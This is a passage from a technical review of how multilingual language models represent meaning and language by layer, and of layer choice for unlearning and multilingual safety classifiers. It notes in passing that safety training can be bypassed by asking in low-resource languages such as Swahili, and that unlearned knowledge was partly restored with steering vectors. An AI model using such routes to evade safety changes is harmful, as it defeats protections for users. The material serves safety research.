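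In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied it to the three sizes of Llama 2, whose training data is about 90% English. They needed prompts with one obvious next word in one identifiable language, so they found 139 single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations. The three tasks were translating a French word into Chinese after four examples, repeating a Chinese word, and filling a gap in a Chinese sentence.

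In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Then the English word rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word overtook it later and rose steeply over the last five layers. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the changes came at these depths:

- In layers 1–40, the lens gave almost random tokens. The uncertainty was about 14 bits, equivalent to choosing among some 16,000 equally likely tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.
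- In layers 41–70, the uncertainty fell to one or two bits and English dominated.
- In layers 71–80, the Chinese word took over.

Wendler and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the model translates into English and works there. The lens only registers the part of a hidden state that points towards token vectors. They measured the size of that part relative to how closely the token vectors point towards one another, and it stayed at about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30%. So most of the state in the English phase lay in directions that the lens doesn't register.

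The conversion to probabilities is exponential, so it also exaggerates small differences. A token whose score is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times the probability. English can dominate the readout even when the hidden state is only slightly closer to English words. Wendler and colleagues therefore suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts are closer to English words than to words in other languages because so much of the training data was in English.

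Tokenization seems to affect the readout as well. In the repetition task, Chinese rose alongside English, while English rose first in the other languages. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

Later models only partly fit the English account. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models multiple-choice questions in many languages. At every fourth layer, they used the lens to compare the probability of the answers in the question's language with that of their English translations. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, the English translations were more probable in the middle layers, much as in Llama 2. In Gemma 2 27B, the answers in the question's language were more probable from layer 22 onwards, and the 7B and 32B Qwen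 models showed a similar trend.

Lim and colleagues take this to mean that larger models represent each language in its own region rather than in a shared representation. That may be too strong, because Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, in the table above, both have a layer where states group by meaning much more than by language. The lens measures how close a state is to the words of a language, and this can change while a sentence and its translation remain each other's nearest neighbours. Languages can therefore be aligned in the middle layers even if the lens doesn't produce English words there.

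Languages whose answers read out more in their own words tended to benefit less from what the model knew in other languages. On mHellaSwag, a commonsense test in ten languages, this correlation was about −0.9 or stronger in all three Qwen models. On Belebele, which covers 122 languages, it was −0.5 in the 3B model and zero in the 32B model. The Belebele results, based on many more languages, suggest that the link weakens as models grow.

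### Copying hidden states between prompts

Activation patching tests how the model uses its hidden states, which the logit lens and the similarity measures only describe. The researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the same layer of the other, and lets the second run continue. If the output changes, the copied state contained something that the later layers use.

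In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether the concept and the language in a hidden state can change separately. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the last token's hidden state from the German–Italian run into the French–Chinese run, one layer at a time, and averaged the results across 200 such pairs of prompts.

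When the last token's activation was copied after any of layers 0 to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. From layer 12 to about layer 16, it answered "limone" (Italian for "lemon"), and in later layers it answered "libro" (Italian for "book"). So the last token represents the output language by layer 12, but the concept only from around layer 16. Between those layers, a researcher can change the language of the answer without changing its meaning.

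This result fits two hypotheses. The state may be the sum of a concept part and a language part:

z = z_C + z_ℓ

Or the two may be entangled, so that the German "book" and the Spanish "book" are different things to the model, and it needs a separate procedure for translating each pair of languages. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states of the same concept in k languages. If the states are sums, the average is

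(1/k) Σ zᵢ = z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓᵢ

If hidden states represent concept and language separately, averaging them across languages preserves the concept and blurs the language parts together. If the two are entangled, the average is a mixture that no translation procedure fits, and performance should drop.

In one experiment, researchers took words for the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and averaged the states at each word's last token. They then used this average to replace the state of a French word the model was translating into Chinese, at a given layer and all later ones. The model gave the Chinese word for the concept a higher probability than when the replacement state came from a single language. This worked only if the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier, because after that the prompt's last token had already picked up the concept from the French word.

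The benefit of averaging seems to come from combining languages rather than from reducing noise, because averaging over different example translations while keeping the two languages fixed didn't increase the probability. Averaging across languages gave the same improvement in five other models: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The model could also define the concept from an averaged state about as well as from the word itself, or slightly better.

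This is good evidence that concepts and languages are separable, at least for simple nouns with clear translations. It is weaker evidence about whether the concepts are neutral between languages, because averaging the states would work just as well if every language's word for "book" led to a state near the English "book".

The patching results also show that token position matters as well as depth when choosing a layer. At layer 14 of Llama 2 7B, the last token of a translation prompt contains the output language but not yet the concept, while the concept is available at the token of the word being translated. A similarity curve computed from last tokens can therefore differ from one computed from averages over all tokens. The task matters too. Dumas and colleagues note that a parallel study of factual recall found the opposite order, with the concept entering before the language.

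### Training a model without English

If sharing in the middle layers depends on a dominant language, it should disappear when no language dominates. To control the training data, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained eight on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20, 50, 70 or 90% of the data and the other languages sharing the rest equally. Four of these had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and were trained on web text. The other four had 4 layers and about 69 million parameters, and were trained on translated children's stories. Another 12-layer model was trained on the four non-English languages, at 25% each. All the models used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of the five languages.

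To see what the layers represent, they trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features serve to predict what the model's MLPs add, not to reconstruct the hidden state. At each layer it reads the hidden state h_ℓ that enters the MLP and computes a list of features:

z_ℓ = ReLU(W_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the training penalises active features, so only a few are above zero at a time. The transcoder then predicts the MLP output at layer ℓ′ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

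m̂_ℓ′ = Σ W_{ℓ→ℓ′} z_ℓ + c_ℓ′, summed over all ℓ ≤ ℓ′

A feature from layer 3 can contribute directly to the output at layer 8, so researchers can trace which features lead to which others, and from there to the predicted token. They call this diagram an attribution graph.

Each feature then gets a multilingual score. Let p_l be the share of the text sequences activating the feature that are in language l. The score is the entropy of these shares, scaled so that the maximum is 1:

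H = −Σ p_l log p_l / log(number of languages)

With five languages, a feature active only in Arabic scores 0, one equally active in French and German scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. Harrasse and colleagues averaged these scores at each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

In the 12-layer models, the average was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English. The model without English had the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6 (the middle two, counting from 0), so languages can align in the middle layers without English or any other dominant language. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B also showed the general pattern.

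A deep enough transformer probably tends to develop middle layers that are shared across languages when it learns several languages together. Harrasse and colleagues make the stronger claim that this is a fundamental property of the architecture, but in the 4-layer models all layers had similar scores. The pattern may need a minimum depth, as they suggest, but those models also learned from simpler text, which could also explain the result.

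The score measures whether a feature is active in many languages, not whether a sentence and its translation activate the same features, so a feature for commas could score close to 1. The attribution graphs help address this limitation because they come from equivalent prompts. For example, when the models completed "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" in each of the five languages, the graphs contained the same kind of multilingual clusters in the middle layers. Predictions of function words, such as the word after "It was a piece", relied on language-specific features instead. So alignment may be stronger for content words than for grammar, and a similarity score averaged over whole sentences mixes the two.

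The late layers contain a few features that are active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in one language. Setting one language's features to zero and adding another's made words in the second language much more likely, although getting exactly the right word usually took further adjustment. When Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features changed most in the late layers. Both results fit the explanation that the last layers turn shared content into tokens of a particular language.

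### How training data and tokens shape the middle

Sharing in the middle layers doesn't require English, but the training data affects which concepts each language shares. Harrasse and colleagues asked their models for the opposite of "men" in all five languages. In the model trained on 90% English, a cluster of features for men and women was active for most languages but missing for Arabic, and the model got the Arabic answer wrong. Adding the cluster's features by hand corrected that answer. In the model trained on 50% English, the cluster appeared for Arabic too. A layer can be well aligned on average even when one language lacks some of the shared features.

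They also report that features specific to other languages overlap more with English ones as the share of English grows, from 77% in the model with 20% English to 84% in the one with 90%. These figures are hard to reconcile with their definition, under which a feature belongs to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then belong to two languages only if its activating sequences were split exactly in half between them, so overlaps near 80% would be practically impossible. They presumably used a different definition to calculate the overlap.

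Arabic shows the effect of tokenization. Although the tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of each language, it used 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word. Of the Arabic fragments, 89% had no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English ones. For example, the tokenizer splits the Arabic word for "radar" into three pieces that don't line up with the article and the noun, but splits "reading" into "read" and "ing".

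According to the attribution graphs, layers 0 to 3, a third of a 12-layer model, use much of their capacity to reassemble Arabic words that the tokenizer has split into fragments. When words are not split this way, those with the same meaning in different languages can connect as early as layer 0. Arabic still takes part in the shared representation at layers 5 and 6, so fragmentation appears to delay alignment without preventing it.

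The evidence for this delay is mostly qualitative, since Harrasse and colleagues grouped features into clusters by hand when they seemed to have similar functions. If the delay is real, a curve averaged over many languages will hide it. An early layer could look well aligned because French, German and English already match there, even though the model has not yet combined the fragments of Arabic words. The researcher would need to check each language's curve separately, especially for languages with many fragments per word.

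### Language clusters at every layer

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) challenge the idea of language-neutral middle layers altogether. They took 400,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and ran them through Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence's tokens, then averaged the results over all sentences in each language to get a centroid for each language at each layer. At each layer, they checked which of the three centroids each sentence was closest to.

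If a layer's representations didn't depend on language, about a third of the sentences would be closest to their own language's centroid. The share was at least 98% for every language at layers 1, 8 and 16. Across all 16 layers, the lowest figure was 96.5%, for Spanish at layer 2. Martins and Dunn repeated the test with transcripts of TED talks, where the lowest figure was 92.1%, for French at layer 3. At layer 8, in the middle of the model, the share for the talks was 96 to 98%. The small dips therefore don't occur at the depth where other studies find the most sharing between languages.

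Some sentences are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish. Martins and Dunn collected 70 of these, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"), and placed a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each. They then measured how far the ambiguous sentence moved towards that language's centroid, leaving the added sentence out of the average. It moved less in the first and last layers than in the layers between them. They conclude that the outer layers identify the language more firmly, so there is a difference with depth even in their own data.

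A further test used a simple linear classifier at each layer to identify which of 200 languages a sentence was in, with 5,000 sentences per language and a fifth of them kept for testing. Each classifier was scored by F1, which combines how many of a language's sentences it finds with how often it is right when it names that language. The average F1 was 0.91 at layer 1 and never fell below 0.88. Spanish became slightly easier to identify towards the middle layers, where its F1 reached 0.97, up from 0.93 at layer 1. Hindi was harder, at about 0.76, because several other languages in the data use the same script.

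These results come from one small model, as Martins and Dunn acknowledge, and the centroid tests cover only three related languages. The centroids were computed from parliamentary speech and don't work well on other kinds of text. At layer 15, all 70 ambiguous sentences were closest to the French centroid, even those that followed a clearly Portuguese or Spanish sentence. Distance to these centroids must therefore reflect something besides language, perhaps the length or style of the text.

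Language information is present at every depth. This classifier result is harder to question, and it agrees with what others have found in larger models.

### How meaning and language can both be clear

Martins and Dunn also say that language remains the main factor organising the hidden states, even when the content is the same. The centroid test can't establish that, because a very small difference between languages can produce figures like theirs.

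Suppose each sentence's state is a content part plus a language part, as in the sum that Dumas and colleagues tested. Let the content part have a length of 10, spread evenly over the 2,048 dimensions of Llama 3.2 1B and centred on zero, and let the language parts of Spanish and Portuguese differ by a vector of length 1. The distances from a Spanish sentence are then roughly:

| From a Spanish sentence to | Distance |
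|---|---|
| its Portuguese translation | 1 |
| an unrelated Spanish sentence | 14.1 |
| the Spanish centroid | 10 |
| the Portuguese centroid | 10.05 |

The translation is by far the closest sentence, so a retrieval test would find it every time. The Spanish centroid is also closer than the Portuguese one, but only by 0.05. The sentence is closer to the wrong centroid only if its content part extends more than 0.5 towards Portuguese. The content part has a standard deviation of 10/√2,048 ≈ 0.22 along any one direction, so this happens for about 1.2% of sentences. The other 98.8% are closest to their own language's centroid, although language accounts for only about 0.25% of the variance.

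Real hidden states are less tidy, and the difference between languages may be much larger, but the centroid test would give nearly the same result either way. A centroid is an average over thousands of sentences, so differences in content cancel out and only language determines which centroid is closer. Martins and Dunn also found that sentences are on average more than a standard deviation closer to their own language's centroid, but standardising the distances removes the information about how large the language difference is compared with differences in content. They concede that these layers may contain shared concepts, and suggest describing layers as more or less language-specific instead of sorting them into two categories.

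A classifier's task is even easier than the centroid test because it can use just the few directions that separate languages, while a similarity measure depends on every direction.

Results from the same models support the view that grouping by meaning and grouping by language coexist. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that grouping by meaning exceeded grouping by language most at layer 14, and the classifiers in *CLaS-Bench* identified the language almost perfectly from the same layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, Martins and Dunn found language clusters throughout, while Harrasse and colleagues found the most multilingual features in the middle layers.

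It would be evidence against a shared representation in the middle layers if translations were no closer to each other than unrelated sentences after subtracting each language's average. Near-perfect language identification from these layers is not such evidence, but it does make the name "language-agnostic layer" misleading, because an intervention there still acts on states that contain information about which language the text is in.

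### Why average language vectors give a different curve

*CLaS-Bench* also reports a result that seems to contradict the middle peak. Its language vectors are average hidden states over ten million tokens of web text per language. When Gurgurov and colleagues compared these vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine similarity between languages fell steadily with depth and was lowest in layers 22 to 32, so by this measure languages are most alike in the earliest layers. Neurons that respond mainly to one language were also concentrated late, in layers 24 to 28. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that early layers are language-agnostic and later ones language-specific.

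But these vectors contain almost nothing about individual sentences, because averaging removes what is specific to each one, as it does with centroids. They can show how far apart the languages are overall, but not whether a sentence lies near its translation.

The high similarity in the early layers may come from a component that all hidden states share. Suppose each language's average hidden state is a common vector of length 10 plus a language-specific offset, and the offsets are perpendicular to the common vector and to each other. If the offsets have length 1, the cosine between two languages' averages is 100/101, or 0.99. If the offsets have length 5, it is 100/125, or 0.80. The cosine falls as the offsets grow relative to the common vector, whether translations match more or less closely. A classifier could still identify the language easily in an early layer where the cosine is 0.99,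 since it only needs the offsets to be consistent.

The two curves can both be accurate for the same model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vectors for whole languages become less similar from the first layer to the last, while sentences with the same meaning in different languages become more similar until about layer 14 and then less similar. Choosing the layer with the most similar language vectors would therefore select one of the first few, where the model may still be combining word fragments into words.

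## Which layer suits a change meant to hold in every language?

Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, or removing dangerous knowledge from it, achieves little if a user can get around the change by asking in Swahili. Developers rarely have training data in every language, so a change trained in a few languages has to carry over to the rest. A layer where a sentence and its translations have similar hidden states seems like the natural place to make the change.

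### Forgetting in one language at a time

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that the effect stays largely within the language used for that training. Li and colleagues saw the same in Llama-3.1-8B, using school chemistry as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained all layers with gradient ascent, which makes the correct answers less likely. Unlearning in Hindi cut Hindi accuracy from 64% to 2% and did not change accuracy in the other six languages. Unlearning in English cut English accuracy from 86% to 28%, but the other languages still scored 43 to 55%.

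How far forgetting spreads also depends on the pair of languages. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about invented authors in one language, had them unlearn some of the facts in another, and then tested the models on those facts in five languages. When Qwen2.5-7B had learned the facts in Turkish, unlearning them in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points out of 99, while unlearning them in Chinese lowered it by 17. When it had learned them in English, unlearning them in Chinese lowered its English score by 7 points out of 93.

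Xiang and colleagues also compared hidden states before and after unlearning. The early and middle layers still aligned the languages much as before, and most of the change was in the later layers. Adding a steering vector while the model ran restored much of the lost knowledge in several languages. So this kind of training seems mostly to stop the model from producing the answer while leaving the knowledge in place. An edit to the layers shared across languages might change the knowledge itself.

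### MUTE: choosing a layer to erase from

Li and colleagues designed MUTE (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure) to make such an edit. It chooses the layer in four steps:

1. At each layer, compute CKA for every pair of languages and take the average.
2. Keep the layers where this average is at least as high as the mean over all layers.
3. Of those, keep the layers where LRDS, which is high when hidden states cluster by language, is at most α times its lowest value in the model. (This α has nothing to do with steering strength.)
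4. Pick one layer from the remaining region, depending on the unlearning algorithm.

The thresholds and regions for the three models were:

| Model | Layers | Mean CKA | Lowest LRDS | α | Region | Main layer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.647 | 0.0039 | 2.5 | 8–23 | 9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 0.512 | 0.0287 | 1.5 | 19–24 | 19 |
| BLOOM-7b1 | 30 | 0.642 | 0.0017 | 4.4 | 5–22 | 5 |

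For algorithms that train the weights over many steps, MUTE chooses the earliest layer in the region where CKA is near its peak, so that the disruption passes through as many later layers as possible. For SLUG, which makes a single large update, MUTE chooses the deepest layer in that region, on the grounds that concepts are more fully formed there.

The main experiments use RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), an existing algorithm that turns the hidden states of unwanted material into noise. It minimises

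‖h_ℓ(f) − c·u‖² + β‖h_ℓ(r) − h⁰_ℓ(r)‖²

Here f is a text to forget, r is a text to retain, and h⁰ is the hidden state in the original model. The first term pushes the state for f towards a fixed random direction u, scaled to length c. The second term, weighted by β, keeps the state for r close to its original value. The original RMU updates three neighbouring layers, but MUTE updates only the chosen one.

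To have something to erase, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on 203 chemistry questions and 2,000 history and law questions in seven languages. RMU then trained on English, Spanish and Portuguese only, with chemistry to forget and history and law to retain. German, French, Hindi and Italian served to test whether the change carried over. The accuracies below, in percent, are averages over languages, except for the German column:

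| Layer edited | Chemistry, all seven | History and law, three trained | History and law, four others | History and law, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 69.3 | 51.5 | 58 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 47.3 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 61.7 | 31.8 | 35 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 65.3 | 46.8 | 49 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 49.8 | 56 |
| 30 | 74.0 | 69.3 | 51.5 | 58 |

Editing layer 2 removes the chemistry but also nearly everything else in the languages that RMU didn't train on. Editing layer 30 removes nothing, even in English. Editing layer 9 or 16 removes the chemistry and keeps most of the rest. The choice of training languages mattered little. When RMU trained on German, French and Italian instead, editing layer 9 left scores of about 1% on chemistry and 54% on history and law, down from 55% on history and law before the edit. The edit also removed the chemistry in Hindi, the only one of the seven languages written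 in another script, while the history and law score fell only from 23% to 20%.

This is a large effect, but the test questions are the same 203 questions that RMU trained on, or their translations. The results therefore show that forgetting a question carries over to its translation. The experiment did not test whether the model also forgot chemistry outside those questions.

The accuracies near zero are also odd, because the questions are multiple-choice with four options, and a model that had lost the knowledge but still picked an option would score about 25%. Llama scored only 12% on the English chemistry questions before any fine-tuning, so the scoring presumably requires an answer in a particular form. After RMU, the model probably fails to give a usable answer. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) supports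 this explanation, reporting that RMU lowers the model's confidence in its next token and leads to wrong or nonsensical responses.

Li and colleagues argue that the knowledge is gone because the logit lens no longer detects it. After the edit at layer 9, the probability of the correct English answer fell from 29.4% to 1.5%, while the probabilities for history and law barely changed. But the logit lens measures only the part of a hidden state that points towards token vectors, and RMU trains the state to point in a random direction. We would therefore expect a low reading even if the later layers could still use what remains. Trying to restore the knowledge with a steering vector, as Xiang and colleagues did, would be a harder test.

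### How much the rule contributes

The results for Llama support editing somewhere in the middle, but they give much less support to this particular rule. Layers 8–23 make up half the model, so a layer picked at random would fall in that region half the time. Within the region, the rule picked layer 9, but editing at layer 16 erased more and retained more.

The region also depends on α, which Li and colleagues set separately for each model. They recommend plotting the curves and choosing α so that the region includes the flat stretch where LRDS is low, which means someone has to judge by eye where the region ends. When they changed α by 0.5, the main chosen layers stayed inside the region in all three models. The far edge is less stable, since Llama's region ends at layer 23 with α = 2.5 but at layer 17 with α = 2.

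That edge determines the layer for SLUG. The formula takes the deepest layer in the region, layer 23, but the experiments use layer 20. Li and colleagues call layer 20 the deepest layer in one place and elsewhere say it gave the best balance of the layers they tried. They didn't report a result for layer 23. With α = 2, even layer 20 would be outside the region.

Qwen is a better test than Llama because its region is narrow. These are the average accuracies, in percent, over 12 languages:

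| Layer edited | In the region? | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.6 | 14.8 |
| 2 | No | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| 12 | No | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 15 | No | 28.2 | 13.3 |
| 19 | Yes (chosen) | 15.8 | 13.3 |
| 23 | Yes | 33.7 | 14.0 |

The rule excluded layer 12, arguably the best layer tested, because it comes seven layers before the region starts. Unlearning there erased far more of the target knowledge than unlearning at the chosen layer and retained nearly as much of the rest, so anyone mainly concerned with removing the knowledge would prefer it. The rule also included layer 23, one of the worst layers tested, which Li and colleagues use as their example of a deep layer where unlearning fails.

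The BLOOM results are weak evidence either way. Intervening at layer 5, the chosen layer, erased all the chemistry and left a score of 6.4% on history and law, but the score was 6.0% at layer 2 and only 4.0% at layer 15, which is well inside the region. The fine-tuned model scored 7.8% before the intervention, so there was little to retain and the differences are tiny.

MUTE did much better than gradient ascent on all layers, but the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of layer because MUTE also used a different algorithm. Li and colleagues tried only two learning rates for gradient ascent with the same three languages. One erased the chemistry but cut history and law to 20%, and the other kept history and law at 62% but left chemistry at 56%.

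### Why the ends fail

The damage from editing layer 2 turns out to depend on the algorithm. SimNPO trains on the model's output instead of its hidden states: it lowers the probability of the correct answers, with a correction for their length. Li and colleagues let it update one layer of Llama at a time:

| Layer edited with SimNPO | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 55.3 |
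| 3 | 0.6 | 60.4 |
| 9 | 0.0 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 4.0 | 57.7 |
| 30 | 68.9 | 58.1 |

These are again averages over the seven languages, and the unedited model scored 59.1% on history and law. At layer 2, SimNPO left German at 51%, compared with 1% under RMU. Editing layer 3 retained slightly more than editing the chosen layer 9. So early layers aren't inherently too fragile to edit, and with SimNPO there is little reason to measure alignment first, as long as the edit isn't near the output.

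SLUG gave the opposite result. At layer 9, which is inside the region, its single update brought accuracy to 0% on everything, in every language. High alignment therefore doesn't protect a layer from an update that is too large. At layer 20, accuracy was 35.4% on chemistry and 31.4% on history and law, so the update neither erased nor retained knowledge very well.

RMU may fail at layer 2 because the term that protects retained material covers only English, Spanish and Portuguese texts. If German sentences have rather different hidden states from their translations at that layer, nothing in the training keeps the German states from changing. At layer 9 or 16, where the states are more alike, keeping the English ones unchanged would also preserve the German ones. On this explanation, alignment matters mainly for limiting the damage, since erasing carried over to German at every layer from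 2 to 16 but retention did so only from about layer 9. One test would be to add German history and law texts to the training at layer 2, which should prevent most of the collapse in German if the explanation is right.

Unlearning failed more consistently at layer 30, where it failed with all three algorithms. Li and colleagues say this is because earlier layers have already retrieved the knowledge and the last few only put it into words. They also say that the languages have separated too far by layer 30. That separation can't explain why unlearning failed in English, a language the training used.

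The failure at deep layers could also have a more mundane cause. Dang and colleagues found that RMU's training fails to converge when the hidden state is longer than the target vector, c·u. Hidden states tend to grow with depth, so a value of c that suits an early layer can be too small for a late one. Their modified version, which adjusts c to the length of the hidden state, made unlearning work at most layers. Li and colleagues scaled their random vector to the typical size of a hidden state, but they tuned the settings at their chosen layer and used the same ones at every layer. They also tried other learning rates, regularisation strengths and numbers of steps at deep layers, without success, but the target's length isn't among the settings they list.

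SimNPO has no such target and still failed at layer 30, so length can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps changing one late layer has too little effect, because the update has to counteract a hidden state built up by 29 earlier layers, and only two later layers could amplify the change. Several late layers together can still block an answer, since the unlearning that Xiang and colleagues studied acted mainly in the later layers and did suppress the answers.

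*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) also found poor results at a deep layer, without measuring languages. It compared RMU at layers 11, 22 and 33, found training at layer 33 notably unstable, and recommends the middle layer as the default. A researcher who followed that advice would avoid the poor results at deep layers without computing CKA.

### Recognising harmful requests in the middle

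In LASA, the safety method from Yang and colleagues, a classifier takes the hidden state at the aligned layer as input but doesn't change it. The rule for choosing this layer selects the one with the largest gap between the silhouette scores for meaning and for language, so it needs no threshold and always gives a single layer (layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct).

The classifier is trained only on English, Chinese and Korean. When it detects a harmful request, the system inserts a sentence before the model's reply saying that the model should refuse in the user's language. Yang and colleagues then train the model to act on this sentence using KTO, which trains a model on answers labelled desirable or undesirable. In tests across ten languages and two sets of harmful requests, the average attack success rate (the share of requests that got an unsafe answer) fell from 24.7% to 2.8%.

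Most of that fall doesn't come from the choice of layer. KTO alone, with the same three training languages and no classifier, already brought the rate down to 4.4%:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | All ten languages | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.7% | 52% | 52% |
| KTO alone | 4.4% | 22% | 12% |
| LASA with KTO | 2.8% | 12% | 11% |

The classifier lowered the rate from 4.4% to 2.8%, and Swahili accounts for more than 60% of that drop. The original model did worst in Swahili and Bengali, but in Bengali LASA was barely better than KTO alone. LASA's advantage was much larger in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the Swahili rate over both test sets was 19% with LASA and about 50% with the best other method.

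GPT-4o judged whether the answers were safe. When Yang and colleagues checked 200 of its judgments by hand, 96.5% were right overall but only 80% in Swahili. This casts some doubt on the advantage in Llama, much of which comes from Swahili. The gap in Qwen is probably too wide for judging errors to explain.

Yang and colleagues tested the choice of layer by training the classifier at two layers near Llama's input and two near its output. The attack success rate rose as the classifier moved closer to either end of the model. At the final layer it was 8.0%, higher than with no classifier. This is cleaner evidence about depth than the unlearning experiments, because the classifier only reads the hidden state, so the result can't depend on how large an edit a layer tolerates.

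Plots of the hidden states suggest why layers near the input and output do worse. In those layers, English and Swahili requests form separate clusters, each with its own boundary between harmful and harmless. In the middle layers, harmful requests in both languages lie together, so a boundary learned from English also works for Swahili. The ablation supports reading from the middle, but it compared layer 14 with only four alternatives, all near the ends. It doesn't show whether layer 14 is better than layer 11 or 18, so we don't know whether the silhouette rule finds the best middle layer.

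Even a well-placed classifier needs a model that understands the language. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, Yang and colleagues compared the classifier's accuracy on Swahili requests with the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, in Swahili. The relationship fits the curve

safety accuracy = c · (1 − a·e^(−b · MMLU accuracy))

which rises steeply at first and then levels off. The fit is very close (R² = 0.988), though a curve with three free parameters will fit a handful of models easily. The pattern makes sense in any case: if the model hasn't worked out what a Swahili request means, no layer will contain its meaning. For the same reason, LASA does less well when the harmful intent is implicit and takes several steps of reasoning to infer.

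Safety researchers have also picked layers without comparing languages. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a method by Shin and Hwang that looks for the layers carrying safety features in a model trained to be safe in a well-resourced language. It then transplants those layers into a model specialised in a language with little training data. This improved safety without further training and preserved performance on general benchmarks. The method selects layers for the specific property being transferred, whereas MUTE and LASA look for a layer where any property might transfer.

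### Bringing the languages closer during training

MUTE and LASA use a model's existing alignment. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tried to increase it so that a task learned in a few languages would transfer better to others. They first measured how often a sentence in one language retrieved its translation in another, in all 1,190 directions between 35 languages. In both Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval worked best in the middle layers, although the average over all directions stayed below 50%. Languages with little training data reached less than half of that average.

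They then fine-tuned the models on slot filling in five languages. In this task, the model has to extract details from a command to a voice assistant, such as the time and date from a request to set an alarm. On 25 other languages, accuracy correlated with middle-layer retrieval at 0.56 in Llama and 0.70 in Qwen. Fine-tuning on the task didn't bring the languages any closer together, so Liu and Niehues added a separate alignment loss:

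L = −log [ exp(cos(h_s, h_t)/τ) / Σ_v exp(cos(h_s, h_v)/τ) ]

Here h_s is the average hidden state of a sentence at the chosen layer, h_t is that of its translation, and v runs over the candidate sentences in the batch, including the translation. A smaller τ makes the loss more sensitive to differences in similarity. Suppose a sentence has a cosine of 0.9 with its translation and 0.8 with each of 31 other sentences. With τ = 0.1, the value Liu and Niehues used for Llama, the fraction is only about 0.08 and the loss is high. To lower it, the model has to widen the gap between these similarities, so moving all sentences closer together doesn't help.

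Training alternates between steps on the task and steps on this loss. Their rule for choosing the layer is the simplest of the three. They use the middle layer, which is layer 16 of 32 in Llama. The retrieval curve motivated this choice but didn't determine the exact layer.

In the main slot-filling experiment, the alignment loss used translations between English and five languages where transfer was weak (Welsh, Javanese, Japanese, Swahili and Tagalog). Javanese had only 264 sentence pairs. Average F1 on these five languages rose from 51.7 to 55.5 for Llama and from 41.6 to 46.5 for Qwen. The ten languages that were in neither the task training nor the alignment training are a better test of whether a change holds in every language. Llama's average on those ten rose by about 0.4 points, with gains in five languages (mainly Greek, Icelandic and Turkish) and small losses in the other five.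 So most of the benefit went to the languages that had alignment data. When all the languages had alignment data, the average over the 15 languages without task training reached 63.6, up from 60.2 with task training alone.

The comparison of layers in Llama is less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests:

| Layer with the alignment loss | Slot filling, trained languages (F1) | Slot filling, other languages (F1) | Translation, trained languages (COMET) | Translation from English, other languages (COMET) |
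|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| 8 | 76.8 | 58.0 | 81.2 | 80.1 |
| 16 | 77.0 | 61.7 | 81.5 | 80.7 |
| 32 | 76.6 | 62.0 | 82.0 | 80.2 |

Layer 8 clearly hurt slot filling in new languages, but the final layer (32) did slightly better than the middle one (16). In translation to new languages, the middle layer was ahead by half a point on COMET, an automatic score for translation quality. Differences this small could easily be noise. The better argument for the middle layer is that its gains were more even across new languages, with a standard deviation of 2.6 compared with 3.3 for the final layer in slot filling, and 3.7 compared with 4.2 in translation.

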